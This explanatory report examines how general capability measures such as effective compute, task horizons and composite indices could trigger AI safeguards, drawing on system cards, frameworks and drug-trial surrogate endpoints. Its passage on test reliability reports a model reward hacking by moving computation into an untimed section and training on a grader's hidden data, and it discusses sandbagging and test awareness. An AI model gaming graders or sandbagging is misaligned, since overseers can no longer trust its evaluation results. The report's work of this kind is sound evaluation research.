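# General Capability Trends as Triggers for AI Safeguards

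## Why developers look for alternatives to direct tests of dangerous capabilities

Companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to add stronger safeguards once their models can do certain dangerous things, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. They usually test for each dangerous capability separately. Another approach ties the safeguards to a general measure of progress, such as the length of task a model can finish on its own or its overall score across many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). General measures have become more attractive as problems with the direct tests have emerged.

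### If-then commitments

Developers make these promises in documents called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most advanced models of the day. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to that month's update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will need stronger safeguards. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Lawmakers have started to expect thresholds too, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that defines and assesses them.

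Most frameworks center on an if-then commitment. If a model has a given capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place, and will delay release or further development until it does. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that can advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In this example, the developer may offer the model only in a form from which a determined user reliably fails to extract such advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

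People who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can sign the same if-then commitment, since sceptics expect it to require little beyond testing. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), adds that managers who have written down which safeguards they will need can see that security work may one day delay a product, so they hire for it earlier.

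The developer then has to find out whether the "if" is true. The decisive experiment would give untrained people a model and some laboratory equipment, tell them to build a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use dangerous-capability tests, each of which checks whether a model can do one specific harmful thing or a harmless stand-in for it. A few are laboratory studies, but most are question sets or short computer tasks, which are deliberately easier than doing the actual harm. A model that cannot answer questions about virology presumably cannot coach someone through making a virus, so failing a test is decent evidence that a model is safe. Painter calls this an inability argument. Passing is much less informative, because it only removes one reason for confidence.

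### A virology test and what a pass means

One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety built from multiple-choice questions about virology that include images. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats any score at or above the human expert average of 0.221 as notable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on testing and safeguards released with the model in April, gives the model's score as 0.574. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 0.483.

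Anthropic's CB-1 capability threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Outscoring virologists on multiple-choice questions is quite different from having that ability. Anthropic considers the score alongside other evidence and admits that it is hard to be confident whether the model passes the threshold. It applies the safeguards anyway: classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who may have an exemption, and protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the same approach and reports a score of 0.58.

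This caution is sensible and adds fairly little work once the safeguards exist, but the test now has little influence on the decision. Small differences in its scores are also not very informative. During 2026, Anthropic updated the test software to support the reasoning settings of newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, while Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55 on the new one. Anthropic does not consider these gaps meaningful, and it is probably right. Still, a safeguard triggered by a score of 0.57 would have applied to Opus 5 under the old version and to Mythos 5 under the new one.

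### From a test score to real harm

A second virology test in the Mythos Preview card gives a quite different impression of the model. Anthropic asked PhD biologists with no weapons background to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used Opus 4.6. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic describes as difficult for experts.

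So users of a model that scored more than twice as well as experts on questions still fell well short of a working procedure. The result on procedures probably predicts harm better, since that task is closer to what an attacker would have to do, but even it ends with a written document.

Some automated tests are even less closely tied to real-world risk. In one, a model must design DNA fragments that get past the screening systems of gene-synthesis companies and still assemble into a virus. Anthropic plans to retire this test because its scoring can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would not produce a functional virus. The company also acknowledges that its automated tests may not capture the risk from general improvements that make all biological research more productive. That risk would show up sooner in measures of general capability than in a test of any particular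 weapon-making step.

### Cost, elicitation and models that notice

The tests that most closely simulate real harm are also the slowest. In the protocol trial, each participant had 16 hours over three days, and the comparison group, which had only internet access, had six people. Because these trials are slow, Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview and used its automated tests to argue that the snapshot was about as capable as the finished model. It may skip the trials for models that do not advance the frontier of capability. Expert opinion is not a simple substitute, because experts can disagree widely. When three chemistry specialists rated how much help Mythos 5.1 gave them, two rated it as equal to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it zero.

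Outside testers face the same constraints. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) reported that the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better at tasks with checkable answers. It based that judgement mainly on one AI-research task, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

Test results also depend on elicitation, the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. An inability argument fails if the model could have done better with more help. One task in the Mythos Preview card is to speed up a piece of low-level computer code. Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with the standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts) and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of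 skilled human work and a 300-fold one with forty hours, so the same model fell short of the eight-hour mark with the standard scaffold and passed the forty-hour mark with the experimental one.

More mundane problems can also lower a score. Anthropic had to retest Opus 4.6 after finding a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) when they could handle a million. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests do badly on weapons tests simply because they refuse. Anthropic therefore tests a version without the refusal training, though even that version of Mythos 5.1 sometimes refused.

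Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. The Carnegie Endowment primer warns that a model may pass by memorising similar problems from its training data. It may also engage in reward hacking, scoring well by exploiting the grading instead of doing the work. Mythos Preview did this twice in ways Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In a task to speed up a language model's training, it moved the computation into an untimed part of the program. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's hidden test data and trained on it. Anthropic threw out the affected runs and had people check the top scores.

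A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The worst case for a dangerous-capability test is sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms and so appears safer than it is. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. However, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) says its analysis of misaligned models is limited because models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. This worry is harder to settle than the others, because a model that hid its ability well would get the same scores as a model that lacked it.

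### Saturation in Anthropic's AI-research tests

Better engineering can fix a bug or a weak scaffold, but saturation is harder to fix. A test is saturated when its top scores no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, so the developer learns nothing new when a model passes. The clearest example is a suite of tasks that Anthropic used to check whether its models could speed up AI research. The company described these as rule-out tests. As long as a model failed them, Anthropic could argue that the model lacked skills it would need to seriously accelerate research.

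For five of the tasks, Anthropic gives marks in hours of skilled human work. The scores below are from April 2026, and the score for the first task used the standard scaffold.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 190× | 399× | 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (error; lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | below 5.3 = 40 hours |
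| Speeding up language-model training | 34× | 52× | above 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot | 20.96 | 30.87 | above 12 = 4 hours |
| Writing a novel compiler (complex tests passed) | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |

Mythos Preview passed the four-hour and eight-hour marks on every task. Three tasks also had a forty-hour mark, and the model passed it on all but the compiler task. Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer provided evidence that the model fell short of the threshold, and published the scores only for comparison with earlier models. By September Anthropic had stopped running the suite, and the Mythos 5.1 card has no scores from it.

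The compiler task would have given Anthropic only weak evidence for ruling out the dangerous capability. The pass rate had risen by eleven points in one generation, and a model can presumably be very useful to AI researchers without writing a near-perfect compiler. But passing the other tests did not show that Mythos Preview could replace a researcher, because the tasks are well defined and a computer can score them, and models do best on that kind of work. Once a model passes a rule-out test, the developer can't tell from the result whether the model has the capability.

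In his 2025 talk, Painter described research tasks that METR had designed to take a human expert eight hours. Models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours, and he expected that models might soon saturate even tasks this hard. He suggested that companies might have to base some of their "ifs" on other things, such as incident reports or measures of how much their staff use AI.

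Writing harder tests helps for a while. Anthropic's CoBench places a model in a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scores below that. But Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. CoBench therefore leaves room for higher scores but may still rank two models of similar ability in the wrong order.

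Judgement has mostly replaced the old suite. Anthropic says it placed Mythos 5.1 below the AI-research threshold mainly because staff had used the model heavily and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. It had given the same reason for Mythos Preview, along with a survey of 18 people. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, but it did not do so.

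The staff may well be right, since they know the work and have far more experience of the model than any test could provide. But outsiders cannot check their view, and nobody has said in advance what would change it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card for the next model, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of Anthropic's higher biology threshold but asks what score would have crossed it. He rejects Anthropic's decision on AI research outright, and cites METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9.

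### Four general measures

A general measure would give developers a number that they could set in advance and track across models. Four such measures have attracted the most attention, but unlike direct tests, none has an obvious connection to a particular harm.

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. It is the computation an older method would have needed to match the model's performance.

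A model's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. A 50% horizon of eight hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours.

A composite capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic began reporting one with Mythos Preview, in the same system card where it declared its AI-research test suite exhausted.

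A company can measure research productivity among its own staff as they work with the models. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's total useful output, and the progress multiplier is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up AI progress as a whole. The progress multiplier is usually smaller because research also needs computing power, which doesn't increase just because researchers become more productive.

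## What a quantity must do to serve as a trigger

How good a general measure has to be depends on what a developer uses it for. It can be fairly crude if it only prompts more testing, but it has to be much better if it can delay a product launch.

### Gates, triggers and definitions

A general measure can serve as a gate, a trigger, or a definition of the hazard. Crossing a gate's threshold means only that the developer has to run fuller tests, while crossing a trigger's threshold means it has to add safeguards. The measure defines the hazard when a high enough rate of progress is itself the danger. For example, people worry that AI progress will become too fast for companies and governments to keep up with.

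A gate that decides which models get tested can tolerate many false alarms, because each one leads only to a round of testing. Misses are much worse, because nobody looks closely at a model that falls below the set value. The evidence for a gate should therefore show that models below that value almost never have the dangerous capability, but it doesn't need to show that models above it usually do.

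The European Union's AI Act contains something close to a gate. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model and assess its risks, but may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Act goes further than a gate because it also requires providers above the line to reduce risks and secure their models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends this use of compute and compares it with an EU rule that requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users. Presumably, crossing that line doesn't itself make a platform dangerous, but the number is easy to check and picks out the platforms worth examining. Heim and Koessler want the EU's codes of practice to tie the specific measures for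 AI models to test results.

A trigger needs stronger evidence, because no later test corrects its mistakes. A developer may delay a useful product or turn away legitimate biologists for months if the trigger fires too early, and people can misuse the model before the safeguards are ready if it fires too late. The evidence has to show that the hazard appears near a known value of the measure.

Heim and Koessler sensibly propose that the cruder a proxy for risk is, the less burdensome and less final the duties attached to it should be. They consider compute a very crude proxy because it is connected to harm only through several loose links. More compute lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting data), lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring more risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each quantity in this chain depends only on the one before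 it, with a correlation of 0.9. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.9³, or about 0.73, and compute accounts for just over half of the variation in risk.

They also allow an option between a gate and a full trigger. Crossing a compute threshold can require a developer to take precautions, which it may drop if tests show they are unnecessary. This approach would suit other general measures too, because it limits the burden of a false alarm while keeping the model protected during testing.

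When a measure defines the hazard as progress above a set rate, using it requires evidence that it accurately captures the rate of progress and an argument that progress at that rate would be dangerous. It doesn't require evidence that the measure correlates with a separate harm. The hazard has already arrived when the measure crosses the set value, so a developer that needs time to prepare must act at a lower value. The same index could also be used to decide when to run biology tests, but evidence that it works well for one purpose is weak evidence that it works well for the other.

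### How the Frontier Model Forum compares thresholds

In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, published *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief that compares four types of threshold as proxies for risk.

Compute thresholds are easy to understand and measure, but the Frontier Model Forum considers them "at best" an initial filter. Better algorithms have let developers build high-risk systems with less compute than people expected. A compute rule can therefore miss small models with harmful capabilities while flagging many large, benign ones for evaluation. The Forum's earlier brief, *Measuring Training Compute*, suggested that compute could be one of several signals for when to test capabilities directly.

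Capability thresholds are more closely linked to harm. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Such thresholds can still fail to account for how people would use the system after release, which also affects the harm it does. The Forum calls them an effective compromise because developers can measure capabilities more easily than risk.

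To set outcome thresholds, a developer first lists the outcomes it considers intolerable and describes scenarios in which someone could misuse a model to produce them. It then tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. Meta published a framework of this kind in February 2025. The Forum considers the approach promising, partly because the scenarios should stay relevant as models change. But requiring the model to uniquely enable a scenario could make these thresholds quite permissive. If several companies have equally capable models, each could say that an attacker would have done just as well with a competitor's model.

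The remaining type, a risk threshold, specifies directly how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation regulators have accident records and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. AI developers have little of either, so the paper recommends using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds and relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions.

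The Forum reaches nearly the same view, but it cites this paper and Heim and Koessler's, both of which Koessler co-wrote. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the three sources were independent.

The Forum does not discuss task horizons or composite indices, which probably belong between compute and capability thresholds. They reflect what a model can do more directly than compute does, but a model can score much higher on them by improving at programming and mathematics without learning any virology. Under Heim and Koessler's rule, they could trigger heavier duties than compute could, but lighter ones than a good test of the dangerous capability could.

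### Validity and surrogate endpoints

A trigger quantity must meet four requirements: validity, lead time, precision and resistance to distortion. A measure is valid for a hazard if the hazard appears at about the same value of the measure in every model, however the developer built it. The condition about how the model was built is easy to overlook, and a well-known drug trial shows why it matters.

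Medical researchers often don't have time to find out whether a treatment prevents deaths, so they measure something that changes sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this a surrogate endpoint, a substitute for directly measuring how a patient feels, functions or survives. A glossary from the FDA and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lists lower blood pressure as a validated surrogate for fewer strokes, heart attacks and deaths.

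In the 1980s, suppressing extra heartbeats also looked like a reasonable surrogate. Heart attack survivors who have many premature beats are at greater risk of sudden death, and some drugs suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also reduced the risk. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators recruited 2,309 patients and, for 1,727 of them, found a drug that suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already responded well by the surrogate measure.

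Over an average follow-up of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking matching placebos. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported final counts of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Premature beats did indicate danger, but the drugs evidently harmed patients in a way that counting beats could not detect.

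The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a strict test for surrogates a few months before those first results. In Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the central requirement is that the surrogate captures the whole relationship between the treatment and the true outcome. Once researchers know how the surrogate has behaved, learning which treatment a patient received should tell them nothing more about the patient's risk. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, writes the requirement like this:

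λ_T(t | S(t), Z) = λ_T(t | S(t))

λ_T is the rate at which the true outcome occurs at time t. S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to that time, and Z is the treatment. The surrogate must also help predict the true outcome, and a treatment that changes the surrogate must change the average risk of that outcome. Encainide and flecainide broke the central requirement, since patients taking them died more often even though the drugs had suppressed their extra beats.

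In AI, the surrogate is the general measure and the true outcome is the hazard. The "treatment" is the way a developer builds a model, such as adding more training data, training it on coding problems or removing dangerous biology from the data. Prentice's criterion would require two models with the same score on the general measure to be equally dangerous, however their developers built them.

A model's general capability score is unlikely to be an exact measure of how dangerous it is. A model trained without the virology literature could match another model's score and be much less useful to an attacker, while a model that specialises in biology could become dangerous at an unusually low score. The second case is the more serious problem for a trigger, because the safeguards would come too late.

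A strong correlation across past models does not rule this out. Fleming and DeMets make the same point about drugs in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996). They wanted evidence that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on patients, which is a much stronger condition than correlation.

The analogy is limited because researchers in a drug trial need to know whether changing the surrogate will help patients, while a trigger only has to predict when a hazard will appear. Correlation can be enough for that as long as developers keep building models in roughly the same way. Prentice's criterion is also very demanding. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for writing up trials, describes his criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

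American drug law takes a more practical approach by matching the use of a surrogate to the evidence for it. Under the definition quoted in the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, a surrogate "known to predict" clinical benefit can support traditional approval, while one only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support accelerated approval, a faster route. AI developers could similarly use a measure that is reasonably likely to track a hazard as a gate or to bring in temporary safeguards, but require a measure much closer to a known predictor for a binding trigger.

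Validation will be difficult, though, because it normally requires many cases in which the true outcome occurred, and AI catastrophes will hopefully be very rare. Researchers can compare a general measure with dangerous-capability tests, but those tests are also surrogates. The outcome itself can be hard to define. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but finds that OpenAI has not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to that definition.

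### Lead time, precision and resistance to distortion

Lead time is the interval between the measure crossing its threshold and the hazard appearing. It must be at least as long as the developer needs to put the safeguards in place.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that policies on dangerous capabilities should respond mainly to capabilities that models have demonstrated. It adds that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy access. That argument is a good reason to prefer direct tests for the final decision, but a developer that starts improving its security only when such a model exists is already late. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that a project must report and those that would make it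 pause. A measure of general capability could provide a similar buffer by giving an earlier warning.

How much warning a quantity can provide depends partly on when developers can measure it. Heim and Koessler point out that developers can estimate training compute before training starts. A composite index needs a working model, so any warning about the next model has to come from the scores of earlier ones. If a single new model passes both the trigger level and the level at which the hazard appears, the index gives no lead time.

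Precision is how closely repeated measurements of the same model agree. A measure can be precise without being valid. For example, a developer can calculate compute quite precisely, but it remains a crude guide to risk. A given error matters more when the measure changes slowly. An error of 2.5 points equals two months of progress on an index that rises 15 points a year, and six months on one that rises 5.

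Resistance to distortion is how hard it is to change the reading without a matching change in the hazard. People have more reason to try once the reading has consequences, so a measure tends to become less reliable when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Compute resists distortion fairly well. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer using the same methods cannot reduce its training compute without getting a weaker model, but might lower its score on a particular benchmark while leaving the model almost as capable. Distortion usually pushes the reading in one direction, so averaging more measurements won't remove it.

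### Where to set the trigger

An example with invented numbers shows how the requirements work together. Suppose a composite index rises 15 points a year. Experts expect a certain hazard to appear when the index reaches 165, and their estimate has a standard deviation of 5 points. Measurement error for any one model has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Safeguards take six months to build, and the developer wants a 95% chance of finishing them before the hazard appears.

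The index rises 7.5 points in six months. If there were no uncertainty, the developer could start work at 165 − 7.5, or 157.5. But because the hazard is as likely to come earlier than expected as later, starting there would give the developer only a 50% chance of being ready.

The developer therefore needs a margin for error. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, their combined standard deviation is √(5² + 2.5²), or about 5.6 points. A 95% chance of being ready requires a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, or 9.2 points. The trigger should be set at 157.5 − 9.2, or about 148.

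As a formula, with H for the expected level of the hazard, g for the yearly rise in the index, L for the years needed to build safeguards, and σ_H and σ_M for the two standard deviations:

trigger = H − gL − 1.645 × √(σ_H² + σ_M²)

The hazard is then 16.7 points away on average, or about 13 months. The safeguards take six of those months, so on average the developer has them ready about seven months before it needs them. Being fairly sure of having them in time requires this margin, which could be a serious drawback if the safeguards make the product worse. A 99% chance would add about three months to it.

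The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the 95% target.

| Assumption | Where the trigger belongs | Average time before the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 148.3 | 13.4 months |
| No measurement error | 149.3 | 12.6 months |
| Measurement error of 5 | 145.9 | 15.3 months |
| Hazard appears at exactly 165 | 153.4 | 9.3 months |
| Uncertainty about the hazard of 10 | 140.5 | 19.6 months |
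| Safeguards take 12 months | 140.8 | 19.4 months |
| Index rises 30 points a year | 140.8 | 9.7 months |

In this example, removing the measurement error would let the developer wait less than a month longer, because uncertainty about the hazard accounts for 80% of the combined variance. Spending money on learning where the hazard appears would therefore do more good than rerunning the benchmarks.

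Faster progress is a bigger problem, especially if nobody notices it in time. If the trigger stays at 148.3 and the index starts rising 30 points a year, the developer's chance of being ready falls from 95% to 62%. Developers would most want the trigger to work when AI progress is speeding up.

Distortion has a similar effect. If every reading is 5 points too low, the chance of being ready falls to 77%. The developer could compensate by lowering the trigger by 5 points, but only if it knew about the error, and repeated measurements would not reveal it because they would agree with each other as well as before. Infrequent testing can cause a delay of the same size, even with accurate readings. A developer that measures a new model every four months could detect the crossing as much as 5 points late.

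The least reliable input to a real calculation would probably be the uncertainty about where on the index the hazard appears. Developers can estimate measurement error by repeating a test, and they can see how fast an index has risen, but they have far fewer opportunities to see where a hazard appears. If the experts believe their standard deviation is 5 when it should be 10, a trigger at 148.3 gives the developer an 81% chance of being ready, and the developer could not detect the mistake from the index itself.

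## Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. For a language model, developers usually estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters (weights) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations.

Two models with the same training compute can differ a lot in ability, because developers keep finding better designs, data and training methods. Effective compute adjusts for these improvements. If a developer doubles its training compute and also adopts methods that need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

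### Reading effective compute from a scaling curve

To estimate effective compute, a developer first trains a series of models with one fixed method and plots their loss against their training compute. The points usually lie close to a smooth curve:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. The developer chooses A and α to fit the points. It then measures the loss of a new model and works out how much compute the old method would have needed to match it:

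C_eff = (A / (L_new − E))^(1/α)

Suppose the reducible part of the loss, L − E, falls by 10% each time compute doubles. The old model used 10²⁵ operations and has a reducible loss of 0.500. The new one used 2 × 10²⁵ operations and has a reducible loss of 0.405. The old method would have needed two doublings of compute to reach that loss (0.500 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405), so the new model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ operations. One of the two doublings came from more compute and the other from better methods.

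The curve is quite flat, so a small error in the loss produces a large error in effective compute. If the new model's loss is uncertain by 0.01 in either direction, the fourfold increase could be anywhere from 3.4 to 4.7 times.

Loss also measures what a model can do only indirectly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) therefore defined effective compute by performance on relevant tasks. A K-fold increase in effective compute meant that a pretrained model (one that has finished the first phase of training, learning to predict text) had improved as much as the baseline would have with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to measure performance on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question and said it might switch to another metric.

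### Testing intervals in the early frameworks

Three developers used effective compute to decide when to repeat their dangerous-capability tests. If capabilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute, a developer that tests often enough should not go from a clearly safe model to a dangerous one between tests.

Anthropic chose an interval of 4×. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was stricter, at least on paper, and called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had an interval of 6×, but *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* points out that the company described this as an aim rather than a commitment.

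The table converts these intervals into months, using Anthropic's rough estimates of average progress from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that frontier training compute grew 4.2× a year and that better algorithms contributed 2.8× a year, which together give about 12×. It also informally estimated 3× a year for post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining, which brings the total to about 35×.

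| Framework | Interval | Other reason to test | Time to cross at 12× a year | Time to cross at 35× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2× | Major algorithmic breakthrough | 3.4 months | 2.3 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | Three months of post-training gains | 6.7 months | 4.7 months |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4× | Six months of post-training gains | 6.7 months | 4.7 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | Three months of fine-tuning | 8.7 months | 6.0 months |

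At these rates, the three-month limits would have prompted a test well before effective compute increased 4× or 6×. The compute interval mainly protected against an unusually large jump.

In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and that some had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It found the three-month limit between tests too short and extended it to six months so that teams could spend more time on the quality of the tests. This was reasonable, since a rushed test that underestimates a model gives false reassurance, but it left more time for capabilities to change between tests.

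### The Claude 3.5 Sonnet case

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, showed how much a model could improve without crossing the 4× threshold. In an internal Anthropic test, models had to fix a bug or add a feature in an open-source codebase, given a description of the change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best model.

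Anthropic said that the new model was more capable than Opus but had not reached the 4× increase in effective compute at which its policy required the full set of tests. Although the policy did not require it to, Anthropic ran safety tests covering weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and concluded that the model did not need stronger safeguards.

The effective-compute estimate could be right despite the large gain on one benchmark. Scores can rise quickly once a model becomes good enough to complete all the steps of a task, even if the underlying improvement is modest. The coding test also measured the finished model, including its post-training, whereas Anthropic later defined effective compute as a measure of the pretrained model. Both of Anthropic's statements could therefore be true. But writing and fixing software without help is close to the autonomous abilities that the full tests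 were supposed to check. If a model can improve this much on such a task while staying below 4×, the interval is probably too wide for that hazard.

Anthropic could have made the interval easier to judge by publishing a prediction. For example, it could have published the coding score it expected at a given level of effective compute, and promised to reconsider the interval if a model beat that score by more than ten points. Without a prediction, outsiders could not tell whether the 64% score had surprised the company.

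They also could not check how it had calculated effective compute, and the method can affect whether a model crosses the threshold. Under a common rule of thumb, a developer gets the best performance for a given amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers train smaller models on far more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run. The next table shows three models in a simplified example, where N is the number of parameters in the first.

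| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | N | 20N | 120N² | Baseline |
| B | N/3 | 180N | 360N² | About the same as A |
| C | 3N | 60N | 1,080N² | Much higher |

If the developer counts only operations, neither step reaches 4×, because B uses three times as much compute as A, and C uses three times as much as B. Yet C uses nine times as much compute as A, and nearly all of the resulting improvement appears between B and C. Multiplying each total by the same factor to account for better algorithms would not help, because the ratios would stay the same.

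A developer that estimates effective compute from performance would put A and B at the same level and C nine times higher, so C would trigger the tests. This is the better method for a safety gate, and it matches the definition in Anthropic's 2025 policy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much cheaper to use than Claude 3 Opus, so it may well have been a smaller model trained on extra text, like B. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to confirm this.

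### The sixfold safety buffer

A testing interval protects people only if a model that passes one round of tests will still be safe just before the next. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore included a 6× safety buffer, which meant the tests had to be sensitive enough to give a warning when a model's effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level. With tests at every 4× increase in effective compute, that would leave a margin of 1.5×. Google DeepMind wanted a buffer of at least 6× with tests at every 6× increase, which could leave no margin.

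To set such a buffer, a developer has to predict how a larger model will do on a dangerous-capability test, which is much harder than predicting its loss. For example, suppose a model succeeds on 10% of a test's tasks. If the odds of success triple with each fourfold increase in effective compute, a model with six times as much effective compute will succeed on about 31%. If the odds instead rise tenfold with each fourfold increase, it will succeed on about 69%. A developer with only a few low scores cannot easily tell which case applies.

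In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. The company considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. In its new policy, it dropped the 6× figure and called for informal forecasts of how further training and better elicitation would affect the results.

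Anthropic was right to stop promising a precision it did not have. But it kept the 4× testing interval after dropping the buffer that the interval had relied on. The longer, six-month limit on post-training made this problem worse. At Anthropic's informal estimate of 3× a year, six months of post-training gains are worth about 1.7×. A model just short of both limits would therefore have almost 4 × 1.7, or nearly seven times, the effective compute of the last fully tested model, which is more than the old buffer would have covered.

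Anthropic did keep a safeguard for models just below a capability threshold. The official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than a 4× increase in effective compute until stronger protections were in place. This was sensible, but it depended on the tests showing how close the model was to the threshold.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Public estimates of algorithmic progress are very imprecise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated how long better algorithms take to halve the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. Its 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months. Algorithms become 6.3 times as efficient in a year at the fast end and 1.8 times at the slow end, which compounds to a 40-fold or a threefold gain over two years. Anthropic's figure of 2.8× a year, taken from Epoch's work, implies a halving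 time of about eight months. Epoch's researchers have since described the evidence in this area as "pretty shoddy".

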